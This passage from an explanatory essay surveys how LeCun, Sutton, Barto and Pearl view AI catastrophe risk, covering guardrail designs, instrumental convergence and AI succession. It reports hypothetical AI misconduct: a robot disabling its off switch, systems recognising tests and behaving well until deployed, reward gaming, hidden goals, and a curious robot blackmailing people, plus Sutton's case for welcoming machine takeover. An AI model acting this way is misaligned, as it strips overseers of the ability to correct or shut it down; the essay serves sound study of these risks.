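The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions and relies heavily on the labelling step. The 2026 paper specifies what that step must achieve but does not supply a finished method. The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or dangers that the data give no hint of. A malicious user could ask an accurate Predictor which plan would do the most damage, and would have to get past the guardrail, but the Predictor itself would not refuse to answer.

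The older objection to such designs is that people want machines that do things, and anyone can turn a good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Bengio now argues developers could build a capable agent around it and keep the safety guarantees. It also reports that critics doubt the method would be as solid in practice, and fear it will arrive too late because the leading companies are moving so quickly and matching them is so expensive.

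Bengio responds to the charge of long odds by arguing that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once. "Even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad is not acceptable," he told Wiblin. He used this as a reason to pay for research on alternatives, which is much easier to defend than applying it as a general rule. Such a rule would forbid many technologies, and it ignores the diseases that a slower AI industry might take longer to cure. In his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he complained that the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Scientist AI is his attempt at a solution, but nobody has yet shown that it can match the abilities of the systems it is meant to replace or restrain.

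## Why does LeCun think the danger is negligible?

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and agrees with them on many technical questions, but he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said this to Fortune in an interview published on 1 October 2026. He also dismissed that summer's incidents with AI agents, blaming them on badly built containment.

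In a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, published as LeCun and Manyika (2026) in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun said there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. He also agrees with Bengio that today's large language models are intrinsically unsafe. He still considers the danger negligible because of what he expects engineers to build next, and because he believes it will arrive gradually enough for them to correct their mistakes.

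### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun made his best-known argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. People associate intelligence with dominance, they write, because humans descend from violent social primates whose intelligence helped them win status and raise offspring. Evolution also gave animals an instinct to survive, but in LeCun and Zador's view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so their makers can choose their goals.

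LeCun and Zador base their argument on other clever animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. LeCun thinks the same is true of people, and Business Insider reports that he cited Albert Einstein as an example to the Financial Times in 2023. He has also compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want the boss's job.

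This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes intelligent and immediately wants power, but not to the argument from instrumental convergence, which assumes no such wish. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online argument that followed the article. In it, Stuart Russell made this point by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Suppose the chance of being switched off is 1%. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%, so its best plan includes pressing it, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

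LeCun replied that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. If the designers deduct 10 points for harming anyone and award 1 point for fetching the coffee, pressing the button scores −9 and leaving the person alone scores 0.99. LeCun also thought that subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired objectives do.

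LeCun's reply is reasonable, but it leaves the evolutionary argument much less reassuring than it seemed. A machine with no inherited wish for power can still be dangerous if its objective is wrong, so his position now depends on the claim that competent engineers won't get the objective badly wrong.

The evolutionary argument also assumes that nothing selects among AI systems, which *The selfish machine* questions. Developers keep the models that perform well and discard the others. This may be more like dog breeding than natural selection, and breeding made wolves tamer. Whether developers make AI systems tamer depends on what their tests reward, and Bengio fears that they reward undetected cheating.

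### Why he expects language models to fall short

In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence and called the idea "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks human-level intelligence also requires a world model, the ability to plan and a persistent memory.

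LeCun explained to Manyika that a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A system with one can compare many possible actions before taking any, even in a situation that is new to it. He said a language model on its own doesn't do this kind of search, though developers can add some by having it write many candidate answers and using a second network to choose among them. He also pointed out that human experts can't supply training answers for every possible question. A model that seems brilliant may therefore fail on an unusual version of a simple problem.

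LeCun often compares language models with small children. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In lectures, he has supported this by calculating that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 2 million bytes per second through the optic nerves, or about 100 trillion bytes in total. Developers train a large language model on about as much data. The comparison has the same weakness as Hinton's comparison of networks with human speech, since most of those bytes are repetition. Children born blind receive almost none of them and still come to understand the physical world.

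LeCun doesn't deny that current systems are impressive. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. But a system could do enormous harm through software, persuasion or scientific advice without being able to do physical chores.

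Even if LeCun is right about language models, this part of his argument only delays the danger. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said in 2025 that AI could reach human level within 5 to 10 years, probably through a different design. That isn't much later than Hinton's forecast. If LeCun's own research succeeds, people will soon have to control machines as capable as themselves, and his confidence that they can do so depends on how those machines are designed.

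### Where the guardrails sit

LeCun described that design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from his employer at the time, sets out six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts what would happen after each possible action.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
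- The cost module turns each predicted outcome into a single number, which LeCun calls discomfort.
- Short-term memory records states and their costs.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and already use it to run machinery.

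The guardrails belong in the cost module, which has two parts. Engineers write the first part, the intrinsic cost, in advance, and training can't change it. The intrinsic cost can include penalties for damage or for breaking fixed rules of behaviour. The second part, the critic, learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost.

Suppose a robot built this way has to fetch coffee. Its penalty is 1 point per second plus 1,000 points times the predicted chance of knocking somebody over. The direct route takes 20 seconds and passes a toddler, with a 5% chance of a collision, so its penalty is 20 + 50 = 70 points. A detour takes 35 seconds with a 0.1% chance of a collision, for a penalty of 35 + 1 = 36 points, so the robot takes the detour. The person who wants the coffee can't talk it into the direct route, because nothing they say changes the penalty.

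LeCun thinks the safeguards in his proposed system would work better than those on chatbots. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the training can cover only a sample of these requests, and users keep finding wordings that get through. His system would check the predicted consequences of every plan before acting, even in situations nobody had foreseen.

In February 2026 he contrasted this design with Bengio's proposal for a system without goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his statement. Language models are unsafe, he wrote, because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He argued that an AI should have goals and should "by construction" be able only to fulfil them within its guardrails. He called this the "exact opposite" of Bengio's advice, but in both designs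 a model predicts consequences and a fixed check compares the predicted harm with standards that people have set. LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether the predictions should serve a system that pursues its own objectives.

The world model is the hardest module to build. A program can list the probability of every possible next word, but not of every possible next video frame, because a frame contains far too much detail. LeCun's solution is joint-embedding prediction, in which one network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a short abstract description, and a second network predicts the description of what comes next. Similarly, a driver needs to predict what nearby cars will do but can ignore the movement of each leaf on the trees.

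Training such a system fails if the encoder gives every video the same description, because the system can then predict perfectly without learning anything. Researchers prevent this by penalising descriptions that vary too little from one video to another.

### Can engineers write the right objective?

A guardrail fixed in advance can still fail, because it depends on predictions. If the coffee robot's world model puts the risk on the direct route at 1% instead of 5%, that route scores only 30 points, and the robot goes past the toddler even though nobody has tampered with the penalty.

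Some kinds of harm are also harder to penalise than others. Engineers can probably find the part of the system's description that represents a collision. They would have much more trouble defining deception, manipulation or a gradual accumulation of influence, the behaviours that worry Hinton and Bengio.

LeCun doesn't expect hard-wired rules to cover everything. In the 2019 debate he said autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective, so that people could teach them to behave. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares the critic's learning with the influence of culture, norms and other people. A trainable part makes the design more flexible, but a system's judgement in unfamiliar situations would then come from training, which is where Bengio thinks unwanted goals arise.

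*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that his design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. The rest of the design is also unfinished. Meta AI's 2022 summary acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how to train the critic and the configurator. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, reports improved planning by joint-embedding models on simple control tasks. It also states that these models' ability to support effective planning "remains limited". LeCun's guardrails, like Bengio's, therefore remain a proposal, and nobody has tried them on a system anywhere near as capable as a person.

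In 2019 LeCun also argued with Russell from a real case. He said that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and offered this as proof that people can change an objective when problems appear. Russell answered that the change proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, even though nobody there was extremely stupid.

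Both men have a point, since intelligent engineers did choose a harmful objective and were able to replace it. But Facebook's software had no plans of its own and couldn't oppose the change, so the case is little evidence of how hard it would be to correct a system that can anticipate the correction. LeCun expects correcting such a system to be easier than correcting people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. Bengio replied in the same debate that future systems might be intelligent enough to foil attempts to correct them. LeCun answered that people could use equally powerful AI to set the objectives, but that leaves open how they would get that AI right.

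### Builders who leave out the guardrails

LeCun told an audience in Paris, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). This would be sound advice for a single careful laboratory, but many companies and governments are building AI, and one that skips an expensive safeguard may finish sooner. Bengio asked in 2019 how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed.

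LeCun proposed using AI systems to police other AI systems. He wrote that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue AI would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for that rule, and the defending machine would need good objectives too. He also pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant that people could destroy a machine smarter than themselves, but the example also shows that an attacker can beat a much more sophisticated defender.

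LeCun's support for open-source AI makes the problem harder, because anyone can modify a complete model once a company publishes it. A user with the code for his design could delete the guardrails from its cost module. Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* reports that Hinton mocked LeCun's suggestion that open source might have stopped Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

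LeCun thinks secrecy is more dangerous. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that in 2026 he saw "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people can control AI. He compared attempts to block the technology with resistance to the printing press, and noted that email brought spam and scams, which people then dealt with. But defences against spam can fail often because people can tolerate a lot of it, while a defence against AI catastrophe would have to fail rarely.

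### Learning from crashes

LeCun's favourite comparison is with aircraft. Taylor reports him saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because it hadn't been invented. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects the same with human-level AI. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박지은, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, reports that he went further in Seoul and said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

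The history of the jet airliner supports LeCun up to a point. The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers, and in 1954 two of them broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. Manufacturers built later airliners differently. LeCun acknowledged in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings and that there would be mistakes with AI too.

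Engineers could learn from the Comet because the crashes killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to improve the next version, and a permanent loss of control would also prevent a second attempt. LeCun replies that progress will be gradual, so the first failures will be small. In Seoul he said that AI improves bit by bit in many fields and that no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes him as calling a "hard takeoff" (a sudden jump to overwhelming ability) "utterly impossible".

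If he is right about that, the analogy becomes much stronger, since weak systems would reveal most design errors before powerful ones existed. Some errors could still stay hidden because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may recognise a test and behave well until it is being used. Gradual progress also offers little protection if governments and companies hand over control a little at a time and later find they can't take it back.

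Aviation became safe under regulators who can ground aircraft. LeCun accepts a role for regulation, according to Digital Watch, but in 2023 he opposed rules that would keep AI research "under lock and key". Applied consistently, his aviation analogy would support requiring developers to prove that powerful systems are safe before releasing them. Bengio would welcome that, and would add that some research systems are dangerous before release.

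*Debate between Yann LeCunn, Stuart Russell and more* traces some of the disagreement to working habits. LeCun is an experimentalist who expects to fix problems as they appear, while Russell wants a theory of safe objectives first. Bengio suspected that they also differed in how much risk they would accept. He guessed that LeCun, unlike Russell, would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, though the remaining 0.1% would mean eight million expected deaths.

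### The 2023 quarrel and the harm done by warnings

The disagreement became personal in the autumn of 2023. VentureBeat describes several days of posts in which LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Ng answered one another. Ng had accused large technology companies of lying about some AI risks to bring in regulation that would hurt their competitors. LeCun's criticism was milder. He thought some of the companies' leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and that they believed only people like themselves could be trusted with the technology.

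Hinton then criticised LeCun's confidence, writing that LeCun considered the risk of a takeover tiny and was therefore putting "a miniscule weight on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts". Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* reports that LeCun immediately replied that he just thought their assumptions were wrong.

Hinton's point has some force. If LeCun gave even a one-in-ten chance that Hinton's estimate of 10% was right, he would have to put the risk at about 1%, which isn't negligible. To keep it below 0.1%, he would have to be at least 99% sure that Hinton was mistaken. LeCun's reply is still legitimate. A scientist who has found a false assumption in an argument needn't believe its conclusion just because many colleagues do, especially if they all rely on the same assumption. But he needs to be very sure the assumption is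 false, and his own alternative depends on an unfinished design. According to *Munk AI debate*, a critical commentary on a June 2023 debate in which LeCun faced Bengio, the biggest source of disagreement is that LeCun thinks he knows, at least in outline, how to make human-level AI subservient.

LeCun remained friends with Hinton and Bengio, and that autumn he posted a photograph of the three of them to show it. He has since become harsher about the people who run AI companies. In October 2026 he told Fortune that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "completely deluded". He said that when Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI say AI could kill everyone, it is "incredibly destructive for everybody", because it terrifies the public and damages the industry.

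He had made a more specific charge in May, when he said that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He gave no figures. Such distress is a good reason to choose words carefully and not to present guesses as forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. If they are true, keeping quiet would also do harm.

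## Why do Sutton, Barto and Pearl fit neither side?

LeCun disputes the claim that machines may take control from people. Richard Sutton thinks machines, or people enhanced by them, will eventually take over, and that humanity should be proud of it. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Sutton, signed the 2023 extinction statement, but a reporter who interviewed him two years later wrote that he considered current fears overblown. Judea Pearl shares LeCun's doubts about language models and Hinton's worry about a takeover.

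### Sutton's four steps to succession

Sutton gave his argument most fully in 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
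4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Including augmented humans, people who have used technology to raise their own abilities, makes the conclusion easier to accept because humanity might then keep control in an altered form. But permanently losing control of the future to digital minds is one of the two outcomes that count as AI catastrophe. Taken literally, Sutton's view could imply a p(doom) close to 100%, though he would reject the label.

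Sutton held this view before the warnings of 2023. *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), published by Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific adviser, describes a talk he gave seven months before ChatGPT appeared. He urged researchers to understand intelligence well enough to create beings more intelligent than people, or to become such beings themselves.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all expect machines to match or surpass people, so the second and third steps are mostly common ground. The first is weaker, because countries that disagree about much else have still agreed on narrow prohibitions. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments promised to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't require a shared view of how to run the world either, though it would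 be much harder to agree on and enforce, because the technology is far more valuable and easier to hide.

Sutton also opposes the kind of agreement that could make his first step false. In the abstract of his February 2026 lecture *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argues that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek "decentralized cooperation". Succession looks more certain if governments follow this advice than if they follow the 2025 superintelligence statement. His prediction therefore depends partly on a political choice that he is trying to influence.

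The fourth step is close to Hinton's argument that an intelligent system will find control useful. LeCun would answer that clever people often work for less clever ones, but Sutton is talking about the long run and much larger differences in ability. When Sutton spoke in Toronto in 2023, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. This is hard to accept as a statement about animals, and history gives Sutton's prediction some support. Hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cows in 1768, only 27 years after Europeans first described the species. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance, although his fourth step predicts that power will flow to the most intelligent.

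### The agents Sutton expects

BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that in March 2025 Sutton put the chance of human-like AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. He expects it to come from something other than language models. In 2026 he told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that fluent language is perhaps 20% or 25% of intelligence. By then he had co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, and he thought the goal was "within reach".

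Sutton objected that language models copy what people say and have no goal in the world. Patel replied that a model trained to solve mathematics problems surely has the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, but said an agent can learn about the physical world only by acting in it and seeing what happens.

Sutton holds that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". This puts him further from Bengio than from LeCun, because Bengio wants to build a very capable system with no goals, and by Sutton's definition such a system wouldn't be intelligent.

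Sutton's explanation of how an agent pursues a distant goal also bears on Hinton's argument about subgoals. The agent keeps predicting how well it will do, and treats any rise in that prediction as a reward. Suppose a chess program captures a piece and raises its estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%. That rise makes the program more likely to choose such captures in future, even before the game ends. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning, and Sutton told Patel that a start-up founder learns to work towards a payoff ten years away in the same way.

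An agent that learned like this could also come to value money, computing power or freedom from interruption, if having them reliably raised its predicted success. Sutton did not draw this conclusion, but his theory provides a plausible mechanism for what Hinton fears. He also told Patel that the reward is "arbitrary", meaning the theory works for any goal, so the safety of such an agent would depend heavily on who chose its reward and how well.

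Companies test a language model and then release it with its weights fixed, so the public gets the system they tested. An agent that kept learning would change its weights as it worked, and it could become quite different from the one its developers tested. Sutton sees a version of this danger. He expects an AI to send out copies of itself to learn different things and then merge what they learned, and he warned Patel that the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that take over the AI that absorbs it. He described this as a threat to the AI's own sanity, but it would also endanger anyone who relied on that AI.

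### Offspring, citizens and slaves

Sutton thinks people can choose to see digital minds as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. In his comparison, people are parents who have to let the machines grow up. Hinton also compares people and machines to a family, but he casts the machines as mothers and people as the babies they have to care for.

Rifat reports that Sutton, in his Toronto talk, asked whether some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools. Sutton argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people and machines with different goals could live together peacefully, as people with different goals already do. He was content, however, to leave systems such as self-driving cars without such freedom.

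If an AI system has interests of its own, forcing it to serve people might be wrong, and most arguments for controlling AI ignore this. But people live in peace partly because they are roughly equal in strength, need one another's work, and have police and courts to deal with those who break the rules. A system that could copy itself and needed nobody's labour might lack these reasons to cooperate. Giving AI systems citizenship would also be difficult, since one with a vote could gain more votes by copying itself.

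Patel pressed Sutton on the comparison with children. He pointed out that Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a new generation of them, so kinship alone isn't enough. Sutton answered that most people already have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the state. He also thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

His first answer is weak, because rulers have always needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even powerless citizens some protection. Machines that did all the work would remove that protection. Patel replied to his second answer that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would have been wise to ask what would come next.

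Patel then suggested that people should give AI good values, just as parents try to give their children good values without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel said there probably weren't, but that parents still manage to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton partly agreed, accepting that people might pass on general principles and adding that change should be voluntary instead of imposed. Bengio could agree with both points, so he and Sutton may disagree less about how to treat the first powerful machines than their speeches suggest.

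### Does inevitable mean acceptable?

The four steps are a forecast, and someone who accepted all of them could still think the result would be dreadful. People know they will die, but they still go to the doctor and care about when and how they die. Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and he gave reasons for feeling positive about it that were separate from the forecast.

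One reason is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building a mind would be a great success in that effort. Another is that Sutton sees four great stages in the history of the universe: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things that it designs. Animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but in his view designed minds will understand themselves and design their successors. Sutton also dislikes what he calls a feeling of entitlement, the idea that humans should always have their way because they got here first.

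These reasons would persuade someone who values intelligence wherever it occurs, but they would be much less persuasive to someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to live well, because a magnificent stage in the history of the universe might not include them. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement because it is about what matters.

If succession is inevitable, as Sutton argues, the form it takes matters more. If succession were certain and had a 60% chance of being good for people, research that raised that chance to 70% would improve humanity's prospects by 10 percentage points. If succession had only a 10% chance of happening, the same research would improve them by 1 point. Someone sure that machines will take over therefore has more reason than most to fund work on making them benign.

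Sutton's wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that succession is inevitable, since people who object to it couldn't refuse. Individuals might still decide for themselves whether to augment their minds or work with machines, but they would have to live in a world where others held the power.

Sutton therefore disagrees with Hinton and Bengio largely about values, but he also disputes their forecast. He told BetaKit that "the doomers", a common nickname for people who expect AI catastrophe, "are out of line", and that he was disappointed in researchers who were helping to demonise their own field. His greatest fear is that people will make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he said in Singapore that superintelligent agents were several decades away and would be an "unalloyed good". When a host on the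 Sequoia Capital podcast asked whether success at Oak Lab would make humans irrelevant, he replied, "I don't think that's true at all."

Sutton has given little argument for this optimism, and an unalloyed good is hard to reconcile with the bad outcomes he admitted to Patel. He has instead questioned the motives of those who disagree. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that people and organisations that benefit from the fear have "stoked" it. Some may have, but that doesn't affect whether the fear is justified, and Sutton's own four steps give some reason for it.

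### Barto and the untested bridge

Barto has said much less than Sutton about the far future. In March 2025, when ACM announced their award, he criticized the way companies release their products. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he told the Financial Times, as quoted in Weatherbed's *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers*. He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. He also said that business incentives were driving the companies, and that he would have liked them to concentrate on advancing research. Some reports attributed the warning to both men, but the direct quotations are Barto's.

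LeCun also compares AI with engineering, and he is reassured by the history of aircraft. His analogy is reassuring only if AI companies behave like good aircraft makers. Barto agrees that engineers have learned over time to limit the harm their inventions do, but he said he didn't see AI companies practising what they learned.

This complaint about carelessness doesn't amount to a fear of extinction. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), based on a joint interview, says that Barto and Sutton both thought current fears were overblown, though they expected highly intelligent systems to cause upheaval as society adjusted. Barto is more guarded in the only words Axios quotes from him on the subject. He saw a lot of opportunity for AI to improve life, "assuming sufficient caution is taken".

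None of this contradicts Barto's signature on the 2023 statement, which does not say how large the risk is. He might also have changed his mind between 2023 and 2025, but he hasn't said so in any of these interviews.

Barto is clearer about the technical problem. "The alignment problem is a non-trivial problem," he told Brodsky in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. He hoped that reinforcement learning could lead an AI to adopt its users' values, but admitted, "I don't have a prescription for it." Designers have to specify rewards carefully, he said, or the system may do something unexpected and harmful. In Michigan Engineering's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing*, he told his old university that such systems sometimes learn to do things nobody expected, and that people should "use caution". His admission carries weight because he helped to invent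 the method, which companies now use to train their most capable models.

Barto is interested in giving an agent several rewards instead of one, which may be closer to how brains work. He is pleased to see reinforcement learning used in medicine, and a medical example shows why separate rewards might help. Suppose a system is choosing between two treatments. The first scores 10 for relief and 4 for side effects, and the second scores 7 and 1. If the designers subtract side effects at half weight, the first treatment wins by 8 to 6.5. At double weight, the second wins by 5 to 2. The choice depends on a weight that somebody picked, perhaps without much thought. If the system keeps the scores separate, its designers can require side effects below 2 and then maximize relief, which gives the second treatment. They still have to choose the limit, and the system will ignore any harm they forgot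 to measure.

Some people hope that commercial pressure will solve this problem. In a comment on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, one reader suggested that developers may have to stop systems from gaming their rewards before they can build extremely capable ones, so much of the alignment problem would be solved before the most dangerous systems arrived. The commenter thought this more likely than not, but was ready to change their mind. Preventing reward gaming would not help if an agent pursued exactly the reward it was given and that reward was a bad one.

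Barto would avoid part of the danger by not building such agents. He told Brodsky that he didn't "see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal", and that trying to understand human intelligence is a different project from building a machine to match it. He prefers uses such as robots that help disabled people at home. Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook with him, sees its purpose differently and has spent his career trying to build complete minds. But Barto's preference reduces the danger only if AI companies share it, and several of them have made human-level AI their stated aim.

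### Pearl's robot baby

Pearl doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI because of his own work on cause and effect. He sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. He explained them to the podcaster Ryan Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, with smoking as the example:

- Association: how long do heavy smokers tend to live?
- Intervention: how long would a person live if somebody made them smoke five packs a day?
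- Explanation: would an alert 80-year-old who smokes five packs a day be just as alert if he had never smoked?

Answering a question on one level with data from a lower level requires added assumptions. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but a robot can't learn from the readings alone that moving the needle won't bring rain.

Language models often answer questions on the upper levels well. Pearl thinks they do this by summarising the conclusions of doctors and other writers who already understood the causes. He would test a model by giving it raw patient records, with no access to published articles, and asking it to design experiments. He doesn't think current models could pass.

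The mathematics behind Pearl's objection is sound, but it limits only systems that learn by observation. A system that can act can also gather evidence about interventions. When Peterman asked whether a fleet of robots doing experiments could supply some of what was missing, Pearl answered, "Sure." Developers already train language models to carry out tasks and learn from the results, so his objection applies less to these agents than to models trained only on text.

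This doubt does not reassure Pearl, because he sees nothing to stop researchers from adding the missing abilities. He told Peterman that a system combining language models' statistical skill with reasoning about interventions and explanations could reach human level, "with the danger that it presents to us". In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, Sam Harris (2026) asked him whether a system could improve itself repeatedly and escape human control. Pearl said he saw no "computational impediments to that horrifying dream".

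Pearl thinks a machine might try to control people because of the curiosity it would need to reach human-level intelligence. His example is a baby in a crib, who shakes its toys until it learns that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't, and can then relax because it feels in control. He thinks this curiosity separates people from monkeys, which want bananas but never ask how bananas grow. Because people are part of a robot's surroundings, a robot with the same drive would want to control them too. Pearl imagines it blackmailing people with their secrets and turning them into pets.

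LeCun says that machines will have no urge to dominate because evolution didn't give them one. Pearl answers that developers will have to build in something like that urge, since a machine without curiosity would never become generally intelligent. Sutton unintentionally gave this some support when he told Patel that an agent's reward should include a component for increasing its understanding of its surroundings.

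The weak point in Pearl's argument is the step from understanding to control. Astronomers are curious about stars that they can't move, and most curious people don't enslave other people. Developers could also reward a machine for accurate predictions without rewarding it for influence, as Bengio proposes. Pearl calls his account of curiosity a hypothesis and isn't sure that curiosity is enough for human-level intelligence, but his warning depends only on the weaker claim that developers will find curiosity useful.

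He is equally doubtful about proposals for keeping such a machine in check. Harris described Stuart Russell's idea that an AI should never be certain what people want and should keep trying to find out. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its errand is worth 1 point to its owner and a 20% chance that it would do 2 points of harm. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, it can expect 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 points, because the owner will stop it in the harmful case. The uncertain robot therefore has a reason to let people switch it off, unlike the robot with a fixed goal that Russell described to LeCun in 2019.

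Pearl called this "a nice frame" but said he saw nothing to prevent a new species from getting around its guidelines. He didn't explain why it would want to, and in Russell's design it has a reason not to. Pearl may think that a machine free enough to explore could also change its own aims. If so, he needs to show that it would, since an agent that wants to please its owner would normally see changing its aims as a failure. Still, he told Harris, "I don't think we can imagine an effective alignment," and that scepticism is a fair challenge to anyone who offers a guarantee.

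Unlike Hinton, Pearl refuses to give a probability. When Harris pointed out that some heads of AI companies talk of a 20% risk and carry on, Pearl answered that anyone who says 20% or 5% "cannot put a number there", because no technical method exists for predicting whether people will be able to control such a system. Harris then brought up the atomic bomb physicists, who calculated the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere and found it negligible. They had physics to calculate from, but if Pearl is right, AI researchers have nothing comparable.

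Pearl still continues his research because he wants to understand how people think. He doesn't always sound frightened, either. While talking to Peterman, he wondered whether a just and almighty robot might make a good god, since people would at least know which sacrifices it wanted. He said this was the first time he had thought about it.

### Doubt about today's methods and fear of AI

Pearl, Sutton and LeCun all think language models fall short of human intelligence. Pearl finds what may replace them horrifying, Sutton welcomes it, and LeCun expects engineers to keep it under control. Whether a scientist calls today's systems a dead end is therefore a poor guide to whether they fear future ones.

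Someone can doubt the most popular route to powerful AI without thinking powerful AI is far away. Sutton expects that route to fail, but he gives human-like AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Quoting only his views on the limits of chatbots to reassure readers would leave out this forecast, which might alarm them.

Fear of AI also depends on more than expecting it to become powerful. Hinton and Sutton both expect AI to surpass people and gain power, but they disagree about whether to resist, and evidence about how fast AI is improving can't resolve that. Barto offers no forecast and would prefer that nobody made human-level AI a goal. A person can think a project is unnecessary and its builders careless without expecting it to end the world.

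## Do different ideas of intelligence explain the split?

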